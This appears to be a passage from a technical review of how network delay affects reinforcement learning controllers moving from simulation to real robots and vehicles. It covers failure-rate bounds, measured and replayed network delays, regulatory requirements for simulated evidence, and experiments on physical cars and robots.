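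Let $P_{\text{sim}}$ and $P_{\text{real}}$ be the probabilities of complete episodes in simulation and in reality, including every movement and delay. The total variation distance $D$ is the largest difference between the two for any set of episodes $A$:

$$D = \max_{A} \big|P_{\text{real}}(A) - P_{\text{sim}}(A)\big|$$

The episodes that count as failures are one such set, $F$. The difference for that set can't be larger than the maximum, so

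$$P_{\text{real}}(F) \le P_{\text{sim}}(F) + D$$

A certificate limits the first term on the right. Running more simulated episodes tightens that limit but doesn't reduce $D$.

Delay alone can make $D$ large. Imagine a simulator that is perfect except that its delays stop at the longest one in the sweep, while on the real network 0.1% of control steps exceed that maximum. The real and simulated episodes then have the same probabilities until the first such step, so $D$ is at most the probability that an episode contains one. If late steps occur independently, the probability for an episode of 500 steps is

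$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$$

If the simulated failure rate is at most 5%, the real failure rate could be as high as 44%. This is the worst case, in which every episode with a step delayed beyond the tested range fails. Most policies would probably survive a single late step, but the sweep doesn't test this.

Late steps often come in clusters, as in the one-second gap between frames on Couto and colleagues' miniature car. If the same 0.1% of steps were late but came in outages of 50 steps each, only about 1% of episodes would be affected. The bound would be much lower, but each outage would be far more dangerous than a single late step.

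If late steps occur independently, no more than about one step in 50,000 can exceed the tested maximum delay without adding a percentage point or more to the failure rate. At 20 control steps a second, that is one every 42 minutes. A developer would need recordings from the real network to check that late steps are this rare.

A safe fallback can lower the bound without a better network. Suppose the machine switches to the fallback whenever a delay exceeds the tested maximum, and the fallback fails in 1% of the affected episodes. The late steps then add at most 0.39 × 1%, or about 0.4 percentage points, to the bound. If every missed task counts as a failure, the fallback's failure rate must include episodes in which it stops the machine before the task is finished.

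The total variation distance is less useful for other differences between simulation and reality. If a simulated car's tyre friction is slightly wrong, its path differs slightly from the real car's in every episode. No real path exactly matches a simulated one, so $D$ can be close to 1 even if both cars fail equally often. The same problem arises when a sweep uses constant delays and the real delay varies at every step. The inequality still holds, but a bound of nearly 100% gives no information about the machine.

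### Measuring the gap with paired runs

Developers can avoid this problem by measuring how far the real machine departs from its model and building that error into the simulation. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this with small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot. Their model treated each robot as a point that moves forward and turns. They repeated the following steps:

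1. Drive the robot to a random place and record its position and direction.
2. Give it a random command and record its new state after one model step, which lasted 0.033 s for the wheeled robots and 0.1 s for the four-legged one.
3. Calculate the model's prediction for the same start and command, and measure the difference.

The estimated gap is the largest difference among $N$ such pairs. If the pairs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the probability that another pair from it stays within the gap is at least $1-\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The mathematics is the same as for a certificate without failures. At 95% confidence, the gap covered at least 99.5% of cases for the wheeled robots, based on 600 pairs, and at least 97% for the four-legged robot, based on 100 pairs.

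The team then ran the controllers in a simulation that added a random error, up to the size of the gap, at every step. With 300 such episodes, they could certify a 99% probability of safe behaviour at 95% confidence. On the physical machines, all 40 runs with the wheeled robots and all ten with the four-legged robot succeeded. At 90% confidence, these runs alone show only that the failure rate is below about 6% for the wheeled robots and 21% for the four-legged robot, so the claim that it is at most 1% depends mostly on the simulation and the measured gap.

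That case has a weakness similar to the one caused by rare late steps. The 99.5% applies to a single step, but an episode could last 200 steps. If each step independently had a 0.5% chance of a larger error, 63% of such episodes would contain at least one. The simulated test never includes errors that large.

The random errors are also a poor substitute for delay. An unmodelled delay moves the robot away from its predicted position in the same direction for as long as the command stays the same. If it adds 1 cm per step, the error reaches 1 m after 100 steps, whereas independent random errors of up to 1 cm in either direction mostly cancel and typically total about 6 cm over the same 100 steps. A developer who wants to cover delay should therefore simulate it explicitly and use the random errors for what remains. The pairs should also be collected under deployment conditions, including on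 the same network.

*CORE-RL*'s users could not easily apply this method because it requires a real machine as well as the policy. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) certifies a whole system in a similar way. It uses a simulator to calculate a lower bound on how well the real system can meet its specification, and also identifies the gap between the simulator and the hardware.

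Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, let the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator depend on the robot's state and command. A controller can then allow a large margin where the model is poor and a small one elsewhere. They also account for randomness in the simulator. When they tested an earlier controller designed without accounting for it, 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point ended in a collision. However, they assume that the simulator is close to reality and do not measure the gap between it and a physical robot.

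### What regulators require of simulated evidence

Vehicle regulators accept simulation as evidence but also require manufacturers to justify the simulator. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. Its recitals name criteria for assessing a manufacturer's validation results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains", meaning simulation software and its supporting tools. Part of Annex III sets out the principles for assessing the credibility of these tools and the documentation manufacturers must provide. Another part requires manufacturers to report on vehicles in service.

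The regulation is still in use, and the European Commission (2026) amended it on 3 March 2026. Among other changes, the amendment requires manufacturers to make arrangements with suppliers and other organisations that help develop or operate the system, so that safety management covers their work too. This could matter for delay if another company runs the network or the remote computers, although the amendment isn't specifically about delay.

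The UN adopted its own rules on 24 June 2026, as UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, final changes, 2026) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). *ADS* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) summarises the proposal for the technical regulation, which requires tests in simulation, on a track and in the real world. Manufacturers must also present a safety case, a documented argument that the system can drive safely, and monitor vehicles after they enter service. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

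The rules have been adopted but don't yet apply everywhere. Sandhu and colleagues expect Canada, for example, to update its own vehicle standards in the coming years. A GlobalAutoRegs entry describes draft guidance that explains how to assess the credibility of simulations and adds no new obligations.

The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the UN's draft technical regulation relied on safety assurance rather than explicit performance metrics. The UN rules don't set a simple pass mark like the 5% threshold in *CORE-RL*, so a manufacturer who submits a latency sweep would have to argue that its failure threshold is strict enough and that its simulated delays represent those on the road. A Clopper–Pearson bound could support the first argument, but the second would require measurements from the real system.

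The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) raised a similar problem in its first guidance on machine learning. In a passage quoted in Aviation Today's *EASA awaits industry feedback* (2021), EASA calls for data that represent real operation and says the main challenge is guaranteeing that training on samples carries over to new operational data. The second issue of the guidance (EASA, March 2024) is a concept paper rather than a binding regulation, and covers systems that assist people or make decisions under human oversight.

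In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) finds that the guidance gives developers only limited help with translating assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for its neural networks. A delay limit is comparatively easy to translate. If a developer assumes that sensor data are never more than 250 ms old, the training and test delays have to extend to 250 ms, and the machine has to detect older data and switch to a fallback. The developer also has to record how the limit led to each requirement, so that an assessor can see which tests to repeat if the limit changes.

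## Tests with recorded and real networks

Most latency sweeps generate their delays by a simple rule, such as a constant or a random number between two limits. For more realistic delays, developers can fit a probability distribution to measurements or replay a recording message by message, called trace replay. They can also take delays from real equipment under artificial radio conditions, or connect a simulated machine to its policy over a real network. A real network includes effects that nobody thought to model, but tests on it are slower and harder to repeat.

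### Delays measured on real networks

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Assistance for Resilient Haptic Teleoperation over a 5G Network*, Kokkinis, Hernandez Herranz and Zhang (2026) sent about 100 test packets a second through an indoor 5G cell and timed each round trip. They did this under light load, during heavy downloads to other devices, and during the same downloads with priority for their own control traffic. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* provides two Wi-Fi recordings from a university, one from the library at lunchtime and one from an office after hours. *CALF* uses a Wi-Fi link and an Ethernet cable, each between a desktop computer and a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer.

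| Network | Median (ms) | 95th percentile (ms) | 99th percentile (ms) | Maximum (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G, light load | 14.8 | 22.2 | 29.7 | 90.7 |
| 5G, congested | 113.2 | 494.8 | 520.8 | 588.6 |
| 5G, congested, with priority | 15.7 | 21.8 | 24.8 | 67.6 |
| Library Wi-Fi | up to 8 | not given | 128 | 392 |
| Office Wi-Fi | up to 8 | not given | 40 | 392 |
| Wi-Fi to Raspberry Pi | 34.5 | 68.2 | not given | not given |
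| Ethernet to Raspberry Pi | 8.7 | 14.3 | not given | not given |

(All figures are round trips. The library and office recordings round each delay up to a multiple of 8 ms, and the Raspberry Pi figures include the policy's computing time.)

The type of network is a poor guide to the delay. The same 5G cell had a median delay of 15 ms or 113 ms depending on the other traffic, and priority brought the delay back down even though the cell was just as busy. The median can also obscure rare long delays. In the library, most messages returned within 8 ms, but about one in a hundred took more than 120 ms. Clipping at 80 ms, as Ramstedt and colleagues did, would have reduced all of those longer delays to 80 ms.

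Late messages also tend to arrive in clusters. Both Wi-Fi recordings alternate between calm periods and bursts of long delays. The messages were sent over TCP, which probably contributes to this. TCP resends lost packets and holds back everything sent after them until they arrive, so a single lost packet can delay several messages.

On the congested 5G cell, the delay grew by an average of 5.5 ms per second while a person carried out a task, then partly fell back between attempts. At that rate, a 40-second attempt adds 220 ms. A controller that takes longer to finish the task therefore faces longer delays, and a sweep with preset delays can't reproduce this.

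### Fitted distributions

*A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (Ding and Eskandarian, 2026) simulates an operator driving a car over a mobile network. The delays follow a generalised extreme value distribution based on 4G measurements, a type of distribution that can have a long tail of high values. Commands normally take about 60 ms to reach the car, and further tests go up to 500 ms. At 60 km/h, the 500 ms delay raised the largest speed error from 0.8 to 1.3 km/h and the largest sideways error during a lane change from 0.19 to 0.39 m. The car took 5.5 s to settle at its target speed instead of 1.5 s.

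These small errors are weak evidence about a policy that acts on late data, because the neural network runs on the car, where it uses current measurements to correct for wind, slopes and other disturbances. Only the operator, a simple controller standing in for a person, communicates with the car over the network. Ding and Eskandarian also prove that the tracking error stays bounded under any bounded delay if the operator is well behaved and the neural network can represent the disturbances. But they define this error relative to a path calculated from the commands the car has received, so a car could follow an outdated command with no tracking error and still leave the road.

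A distribution specifies how often long delays occur, but not whether they occur together. The Gilbert–Elliott model groups long delays together by switching between a good and a bad state. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* includes a version in which messages take one or two control steps in the good state and 22 to 24 in the bad one. At each step, the chance of switching is 1 in 125 from good to bad and 1 in 20 from bad to good. The network is therefore in the bad state about 14% of the time, and each bad period lasts 20 steps on average.

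In about two thirds of these bad periods, the first normal message afterwards overtakes all the late ones. The machine then gets no new commands for the whole period, and the late messages are useless when they arrive. If the same 14% of messages were late independently, a given run of five would all be late only about once in 20,000 cases. Two tests with identical delay percentiles can therefore affect a controller very differently.

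For cars controlled from a data centre, developers can also simulate the network alongside the traffic. In such a co-simulation, the delay depends on the car's distance from the radio mast, handovers between masts and how many other vehicles are using the cell. The delay therefore changes with what the car does, unlike one drawn from a fixed distribution. But the delays are only as realistic as the network model, and developers need field measurements to check the rare long ones.

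### Replaying recorded delays

To allow for a delay that is still unknown, ACDA, the algorithm in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, sends the machine a matrix of commands for different possible delays:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}
a_{1,1} & a_{1,2} & \cdots & a_{1,h} \\
a_{2,1} & a_{2,2} & \cdots & a_{2,h} \\
\vdots & \vdots & \ddots & \vdots \\
a_{L,1} & a_{L,2} & \cdots & a_{L,h}
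\end{pmatrix}
$$

The machine chooses a row based on the total delay between the observation and the arrival of the matrix. If the delay is three steps, it picks row three and carries out $a_{3,1}$. If nothing newer arrives by the next step, it continues with $a_{3,2}$, and so on along the row. It discards a matrix if a newer one has already arrived, or if the total delay is more than $L$ steps. The machine measures this delay with its own clock, so it doesn't need to synchronise with the policy's computer.

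To fill row three, the policy needs a prediction of the machine's state three steps after the observation. That state depends on the commands the machine carries out in the meantime, which depend on when earlier matrices arrive. ACDA assumes that those matrices also took three steps to arrive. This assumption is exact under constant delay and works well when delay changes slowly, but it fails when delay suddenly jumps. A learned model then estimates the range of possible states from the observation and the assumed commands, and the policy chooses a command to suit them.

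Each Wi-Fi recording contains 100,000 messages sent 8 ms apart, or about 13 minutes of traffic. The messages were about as large as a 32-by-32 matrix of commands for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Sending these 12-kilobyte messages 125 times a second takes about 12 megabits a second in each direction, enough to slow some networks, so the recording includes the load that such a controller would create. The simulator replayed the delays in their original order.

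With the library delays, ACDA got the highest reward on all five simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it scored 8,369, compared with 4,159 for the next best algorithm. The scores on Hopper were closer, at 3,203 and 2,825.

The main comparison puts two of the strongest competitors, BPQL and VDPO, at a disadvantage. Both are designed for constant delay, so the test held back their commands until 16 steps after the observation, the 99th percentile of the recorded delays, although most messages needed only one step. When further tests let the constant-delay methods assume shorter delays, ACDA had the best score in 15 of the 25 combinations of robot and delay pattern (artificial patterns included). Adapting to the delay still seems useful, but the advantage is less consistent than the main results suggest.

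Ramstedt and colleagues' algorithm, DCAC, had beaten Soft Actor-Critic with delays from their own Wi-Fi recording. With the library delays, it scored lower than Soft Actor-Critic on four of the five robots. The longer delays may be responsible, but the noise added to the robots or changes to the DCAC program could also have contributed. How algorithms rank on one recording is therefore weak evidence of how they will rank on another.

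The tests also used the same recording as the training. A training run of a million steps can go through the whole recording about ten times. Each score is the highest that the algorithm reached at any point during training, apparently from one trained policy per combination. The results are therefore evidence about those 13 minutes in the library, not about the same Wi-Fi on another day. Training on the library recording and testing on the office one would have been a better check.

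Another experiment in the same paper shows that a simulator can understate the effect of delay even when the delays are realistic. The standard versions of these robots always respond to a command in the same way, so a perfect model could predict their current state from old data. The team therefore added random noise to the commands. At a constant delay of three steps, BPQL scored about 5,300 on a simulated humanoid both without noise and with a noise level of 2.5%. At 18 steps, it scored about 5,200 without noise but only 1,700 with it. These scores also come from separately trained policies, so some of the difference may be chance. Even so, a sweep in a perfectly predictable simulator could make a policy look far more tolerant of delay than it would be on a real machine.

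### Delays from an emulated 5G network

Network emulation uses real equipment or network software but recreates the radio conditions artificially. In *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding*, Talli, Mason and colleagues (2025) used round-trip times that other researchers had recorded this way on 5G hardware, with packets sent every 10 ms. These times determine how late an observation reaches the policy in their simulations.

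Their method, HR3L, splits the work between a transmitter near the machine and a remote receiver that chooses the commands. The transmitter compresses the machine's state into a list of features $z_t$, and the receiver predicts how they change with each command:

$$\hat{z}_{t+1} = M^{\top}\begin{pmatrix} z_t \\ \alpha(a_t) \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $M$ is a learned matrix and $\alpha(a_t)$ is an encoded version of the command. If a message is three steps old, the receiver applies this formula three times, using the commands it has issued since. If a message never arrives, the receiver continues from its previous prediction. This is a learned version of the earlier cart calculation. The policy receives the predicted features instead of the old ones.

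Talli and colleagues compared HR3L with PPO on 25 simulated control tasks. At fixed delays of 10 to 30 ms, PPO's average reward was 35% to 45% lower than what the better algorithm earned without delay. With the 5G delays, it was 80% lower. HR3L did about as well with the 5G delays as with fixed ones on most tasks. However, it did worse than PPO on four tasks and failed to learn three of those.

PPO's large drop suggests that a sweep with constant delays of up to 30 ms would have poorly predicted its performance on this network. The 5G delays may have done more damage because they varied or because they were longer, but the paper doesn't report their length. PPO may also have had less information in the 5G test, since the paper describes giving it its past commands only in the fixed-delay test.

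A final test combined the 5G delays with limited bandwidth and discarded every message that arrived after a newer one. HR3L lost 34.9% of its reward compared with ideal communication. A competing method for camera images lost 59.4%, but it had trained with a perfect connection, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of training under network conditions than for the value of HR3L itself.

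### A learned assistant on a live 5G network

Kokkinis and colleagues tested a learned controller on a real 5G network. A person used a haptic device, a control arm that pushes back against the hand, to steer a spaceship through a virtual course. The game ran on a computer next to the core of the 5G network. The player had to avoid an invisible zone of water that they could only feel through the device. In half of the test conditions, a policy trained with PPO shared the steering, and the game averaged the policy's command with the player's.

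With this help, the average completion time fell by 15.5% to 20.6%, with the largest drop on the congested network, and time spent in the water fell by about 40%. The player did better with assistance on the congested network than with priority and no assistance. One trained operator, who knew when the assistant was active, did all 104 runs.

The assistant ran inside the game and received the current state, so it faced no network delay. The player saw an old state, and their steering commands arrived late. The experiment therefore supports placing a learned controller close to the machine, but it can't show how a policy would perform at the player's end of the link.

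### The same policies on a simulated and a real network

*CALF* tests this by running the same policies on a real network and on a simulated version of it. Its main task is CartPole, in which a simulated cart has to keep a pole upright. The policy gets one point per control step until the pole falls, the cart leaves the track or the score reaches 500. In the real-network tests, the cart simulation ran on the Raspberry Pi and the policy ran on the desktop computer.

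The team trained policies under three regimes:

- without any delay,
- with a constant delay of 50 ms, and
- with a full model of the Wi-Fi, which draws each delay from a normal distribution with a mean of 30 ms and a standard deviation of 10 ms and loses 2% of messages.

The policies received several recent observations, from which they could infer the cart's motion, but apparently not the measured delay. The experiment is therefore about domain randomisation rather than delay-conditioned policies. The team trained ten policies under each regime and tested each one for 50 episodes per network. The average scores were:

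| Training | Simulation without delay | Simulated Wi-Fi | Real Ethernet | Real Wi-Fi | Degraded Wi-Fi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 495 | 310 | 288 | 173 | 92 |
| Constant delay | 482 | 468 | 425 | 348 | 218 |
| Full model | 476 | 472 | 458 | 442 | 378 |

In simulated Wi-Fi, the constant-delay policies scored 468 and the full-model policies 472, although the full-model policies had trained on the same network model used in the test. The four-point gap could easily be chance, given how much the ten policies in each group differed. On the real Wi-Fi, the full-model policies led by 94 points, about five times the standard error. A developer who had tested only in simulation would have had no reason to choose the full model over the simpler constant-delay training.

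The simulation ranked the three regimes correctly, but it overestimated their real scores by 137 points without delay training, 120 with constant delay and 30 with the full model. A developer therefore can't measure the gap for one policy and subtract it from another policy's simulated score, and would need to check the transfer assumption separately for each policy.

*MiniGrid*, a simulated maze with a locked door, gave a similar but weaker result. The constant-delay and full-model policies both succeeded in 87% of episodes over simulated Wi-Fi. Over the real Wi-Fi, the constant-delay policy succeeded in 77% and the full-model policy in 81%, a difference that could be due to chance.

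### Why the simulated Wi-Fi was too easy

One likely reason is that the simulated Wi-Fi's delay distribution has a shorter tail, with 95% of delays below about 46 ms, compared with 68 ms in the measurements. The measured figure includes computing time, but this probably explains only part of the difference, because 95% of responses took less than 10 ms when the simulation and the policy both ran on the Raspberry Pi.

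The comparison also depends on how the simulator applies the delay. The model draws a delay for each message, whereas the measurements cover the round trip from observation to command. If the simulator delays both the observation and the command, the 95th percentile of its round trip is about 83 ms, longer than the measured one. The paper compares its model directly with the measured round trip, which suggests one delay per cycle, but it doesn't state this explicitly.

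Another possible reason is that the model draws every delay and every loss independently, so long gaps between messages almost never occur. The paper doesn't report how delays on its real Wi-Fi network were correlated over time. The software can also use recorded delays, but it samples them from the recorded distribution, which preserves the tail but not the order in which the delays occurred.

The Ethernet results suggest that Wi-Fi wasn't the only problem. The policies trained without delay scored 288 over Ethernet and 310 in simulated Wi-Fi, although Ethernet should have been far easier, with a median round trip of 8.7 ms and almost no packet loss, compared with 30 ms in the simulation. Something else about running the task on two computers must have lowered their score, perhaps irregular timing on the Raspberry Pi. The full-model policies outscored the constant-delay policies by 94 points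 on real Wi-Fi, but they were already 33 points ahead on Ethernet. Moving from Ethernet to real Wi-Fi lowered the constant-delay policies' score by 77 points and the full-model policies' score by only 16. This comparison is better evidence of the network's effect than the one between simulated and real Wi-Fi.

The paper also doesn't make clear how the simulated clock related to real time. It mentions control at 50 steps a second, but gives a throughput of only about 20,000 steps an hour for this set-up, or one every 180 ms. Restarting episodes and other overhead may account for the difference. But if the simulation really ran that slowly, a delay of 30 ms would be a small fraction of a control step. Unless readers know whether the cart kept moving while it waited, they can't work out how these delays would affect a real cart.

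The degraded Wi-Fi was partly artificial, because the team used a Linux tool to add delay, jitter and packet loss to the ordinary Wi-Fi. The average delay was 80 ms and the loss rate was 10%. These conditions are far outside those the full model was trained on, so its score of 378 is a sign that such training can help beyond the conditions it covers. But the result may not apply to a network that is slow because of congestion.

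### Which network effects matter in training

*CALF*'s conclusion that jitter and packet loss do more harm than constant delay rests partly on another experiment, in which each policy was trained with only one kind of network problem and then run on the degraded Wi-Fi. Policies trained with constant delay scored 275 on average, compared with 315 for those trained with random delays and 308 for those trained with packet loss.

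In the main comparison, constant-delay training scores only 218 on the same network, not 275, even though both experiments describe a 50 ms delay and ten policies. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which affects the conclusion. Training with random delays has a clear lead of 97 points over the lower score, but its 40-point lead over the higher one could be chance.

The experiment shows which kind of training helps on a network with delay, jitter and packet loss together, but not which of the three does the most harm. To find that out, the team would have had to run the same policies with each problem alone. The advantage of the full model is better supported, because it scored about 100 points or more above constant-delay training on the degraded network in both experiments.

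### From a simulated cart to a robot

The paper predicts that the benefit of network-aware training will carry over to physical robots, but acknowledges that this still needs testing. Its main argument is that network problems are separate from errors in simulated physics. A Wi-Fi link can delay messages to a real cart in the same way as messages to a simulated one, so a policy trained to handle late messages should benefit in both cases.

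This makes some benefit plausible, but its size depends on the machine. Policies trained without delay lost 81% of their score on CartPole and 53% in the maze, where a late command rarely ends the episode, when they moved from the ideal simulation to the degraded Wi-Fi. A robot's slow motors and sensor delays also add to the network delay. If the robot drives behind a wall or away from the access point, its movement changes the delay, so a policy's mistakes can make its connection worse.

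## Tests on physical robots and vehicles

*CALF* ran its policies over a real network, but with a simulated cart. Experiments on physical machines often use software to add an artificial delay. Such experiments can check whether a simulator predicts how the machine responds to a given delay, but not whether it predicts the delays of a real network.

### A small car with measured delay as an input

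Sandha, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic State Transition Delays*, ran an early direct test with DeepRacer, a 1/18-scale car that steers by camera. Their method, Time-in-State RL, gives the policy each camera image along with the measured execution latency (the time the car takes to turn an image into a command) and the measured interval between images. The policy is therefore delay-conditioned, but it lacks the buffer of past commands needed to complete the augmented state. For comparison, the team used domain randomisation to train policies on the same range of delays with only the images as input.

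Such delays can vary even without a communication network. DeepRacer's standard policy takes 15 to 20 ms on the car's graphics processor and up to 34 ms on its main processor. On a small plug-in accelerator, the latency of a simple neural network rose from about 2 ms to 16 ms when other neural networks ran at the same time.

In the training simulator, each episode had a nearly constant latency between 10 and 120 ms. The team trained three models with each method and then drove them on a real track with a 7.3 m centreline. The car's own latency was at most 20 ms, so software added delay to bring the total latency to 20, 60 or 100 ms. At 1.45 m/s, the car covers 14.5 cm in 100 ms, more than half the distance from the centreline to the edge of the track.

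| Latency | Time-in-State, laps completed | 95% interval | Domain randomisation, laps completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 20 of 24 | 63–95% | 20 of 24 | 63–95% |
| 60 ms | 17 of 24 | 49–87% | 11 of 24 | 26–67% |
| 100 ms | 13 of 24 | 33–74% | 7 of 24 | 13–51% |

(The intervals are two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals, which treat every lap as independent.)

If the two methods were equally good, a gap of at least six laps would occur by chance about 14% of the time at each delay alone (60 or 100 ms). A total gap as large as the one observed across both delays would occur about 2.5% of the time, so Time-in-State probably helped.

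However, the 24 laps at each delay came from only three trained models per method. If each model drove eight laps, one domain-randomised model failing all eight could explain the whole gap at 60 ms. Sandha and colleagues don't report laps per model, so readers can't rule this out.

In the simulated sweep, average reward fell for both methods as latency increased, and it was higher for Time-in-State. The real car showed the same pattern, except for the tie at 20 ms. But the sweep gave no prediction of how many laps the car would complete. The reward depended on speed and distance from the centreline, with a penalty for leaving the track, and the simulated track was longer and narrower than the real one. The experiment therefore supports using a sweep to choose between these two methods, but it doesn't test whether a simulated success rate holds on the real car.

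All three latencies were within the training range and stayed fixed during the test. Sandha and colleagues used only simulated robots to test latencies that changed at every step, and Time-in-State again did better.

The real car may still have faced a combination of latency and image interval that was absent from training. During training, the interval was never shorter than the latency, so at a latency of 100 ms, a new image arrived only every 100 ms. The real camera kept recording about 30 images a second, and the team measured intervals of 25 to 45 ms. If the policy received images at these intervals with a latency of 100 ms, it had seen both values in training but never together. A sweep that always changes latency and interval together can't show how a policy handles such combinations.

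The delay input seems to have helped by making the car more cautious. In simulation, the Time-in-State policies lowered their average speed from 1.50 m/s at 20 ms to 1.40 m/s at 100 ms, slowing down mainly in curves. The domain-randomised policies drove at about 1.45 m/s regardless of the delay. On the real track, the domain-randomised policies also swung from side to side more, as expected from late steering corrections.

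Sandha and colleagues also compared measuring the delay with letting a recurrent policy infer it, using HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner. Adding memory raised the best average training reward from 857 to 974 with domain randomisation and from 1,199 to 1,278 with Time-in-State, but required about four times as many training iterations. On this task, measuring the delay therefore earned more reward than inferring it and took less training.

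Domain randomisation can still be far better than ignoring delay. Sandha and colleagues cite a robot-arm experiment by Peng and colleagues in which removing random delays from training reduced real-world success from 89% to 29%.

### A robot arm with the same delays in simulation and reality

*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* compares simulation with a physical Franka Panda arm at total delays of 90 to 290 ms. On the real arm, the mean tracking error was 22% higher than in simulation (4.5 cm versus 3.7 cm), and the largest error was 24% higher (7.8 cm versus 6.3 cm). The team did no retraining or calibration on the real arm.

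Software probably added the delays in the physical test, although the paper doesn't describe how. The arm follows a leader, whose position reaches the policy after a random delay, uniformly distributed between 40 and 240 ms. Another 50 ms pass before the arm carries out the policy's command. According to the paper, these settings were the same as in the simulation, and a real network is very unlikely to produce this exact distribution. The small gap is therefore evidence that the simulated arm resembled the real one, but not that the simulated delays resembled those of a network.

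The leader also followed a preset, repeating path. The policy's success depends largely on predicting where the leader is now, and a person who suddenly changes direction would be harder to predict.

The paper describes 90 to 290 ms as the hardest of its three delay ranges, but for its own method this wasn't true in simulation:

| Total delay | Mean error, learned method | Mean error, conventional controller |
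|---|---|---|
| 170–210 ms | 3.6 cm | 24 cm |
| 90–290 ms | 3.7 cm | 67 cm |
| 250–290 ms | 5.0 cm | 62 cm |

The first two ranges have the same average delay of 190 ms. The wider range nearly tripled the error of the conventional controller, which acts on late data without correcting for the delay, but hardly affected the learned method. The learned method had more trouble with consistently long delays, for which the paper gives no physical result. The paper also doesn't give the number of physical runs or test the other controllers on the real arm, so the learned method's large advantage over them comes only from simulation.

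### Miniature cars with a safety layer

*Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (Smith, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) tests 1/10-scale cars that share their positions, speeds and detected obstacles over a real Wi-Fi link. As with DAROM, each car has current data about itself but delayed data about the others. A policy chooses a manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or braking, and a conventional controller carries it out.

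A safety layer checks the commands using a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is positive when the car is safe and negative when it isn't. For example, $h$ could be the gap to the car in front minus a minimum gap of 0.4 m. The layer allows only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

With $\gamma = 1$ per second and a gap of 1 m, $h$ is 0.6 m, so the gap may shrink at no more than 0.6 m/s. At a gap of 0.5 m, the limit is 0.1 m/s, and at 0.4 m the car may not get any closer. If $h$ starts positive, it can therefore never become negative. At each step, the layer picks the permitted command closest to the one the car would otherwise execute. If no command is safe, the car makes an emergency stop.

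This layer needs an accurate model and the true gap to the car in front, but not the finite list of states that the delay-resilient shields required. If the car in front has braked since its last message, the true gap is smaller than the calculated one. Smith and colleagues therefore enlarge the safety margin, though they don't report by how much. If the gap could shrink at 1 m/s and the data were up to 0.2 s old, the margin would need an extra 0.2 m.

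The team measured a latency of 10 to 20 ms, but the cars sent only five messages a second, so the newest data were more than 200 ms old just before each new message arrived. The age of the data followed the same sawtooth pattern that made Louisell's loop unstable, and this pattern can't be inferred from the latency alone.

In training, the data about other cars were either two steps old or a random zero to five steps old. If a simulated step lasted 100 ms, as on the real cars, two steps would match the maximum age of the real data fairly well.

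The physical tests used two small tracks with zero, one or two obstacles. The following table compares collisions on the three-lane track, added up over the three obstacle settings, with collisions in simulation:

| Method | Simulation, two-step delay | Physical cars |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in training, with safety layer | 2 | 0 |
| No delay in training, with safety layer | 15 | 3 |
| Delay in training, no safety layer | 42 | 6 |
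| Random observation noise in training | 10 | 10 |

(The simulated figures are apparently totals over 50 episodes.)

Delay training combined with the safety layer came first both in simulation and on the physical cars. But training with random noise came second in simulation and last on the cars. Different tracks or too few physical runs might explain the difference. Even when a simulation correctly predicts the best method, its ranking of the others may be wrong.

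Smith and colleagues don't state the number of physical runs, so we can't calculate an upper bound on the collision rate from their result of zero collisions. Even ten runs without a collision would show only that the rate is below 21%, at 90% confidence. They also report identical collision counts on the two tracks for every method and number of obstacles, without explaining why.

The two simulated collisions with the safety layer show that its guarantee didn't fully hold even in simulation. There was one collision with a constant delay of five steps and none with random delays. The margin may have been too small for the delay, or the model of the cars may have been inaccurate.

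These figures probably also reflect differences between training runs. Policies trained for a five-step delay earned a higher return (161.9) than those trained for a one-step delay (120.2), although older data shouldn't make driving easier.

Communication helped despite the delay. The safety layer intervened in 18.7% of cases without messages from other cars and 11.4% with them. On the three-lane track, cars with a safety layer but no communication collided twice.

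### Measuring the delay before training

Developers can also measure a machine's delay first and choose the training range to match. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Booster Gym*, did this for the Booster T1, a humanoid robot. They sent a small step command to a joint and timed how long the joint sensor took to report movement. This took 9 to 12 ms, and the policy's computation added less than 1 ms. They then trained with random delays of 0 to 20 ms.

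The robot walked on grass, stone and a 10-degree slope without further training, and recovered when a 10 kg ball hit it. But the training also varied mass, friction, motor strength and terrain, and the team didn't test a policy trained without random delays. The result shows that the full training method works on this robot, but not how much the random delays contributed.

*Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* reports that tests on the robot showed the policy had to be trained with delay, and states a preference for a constant delay of one step over a random one. The policy runs 30 times a second, so one step is about 33 ms. The paper gives no figures for the comparison, so the preference is useful practical advice but not strong evidence that constant delay works better.

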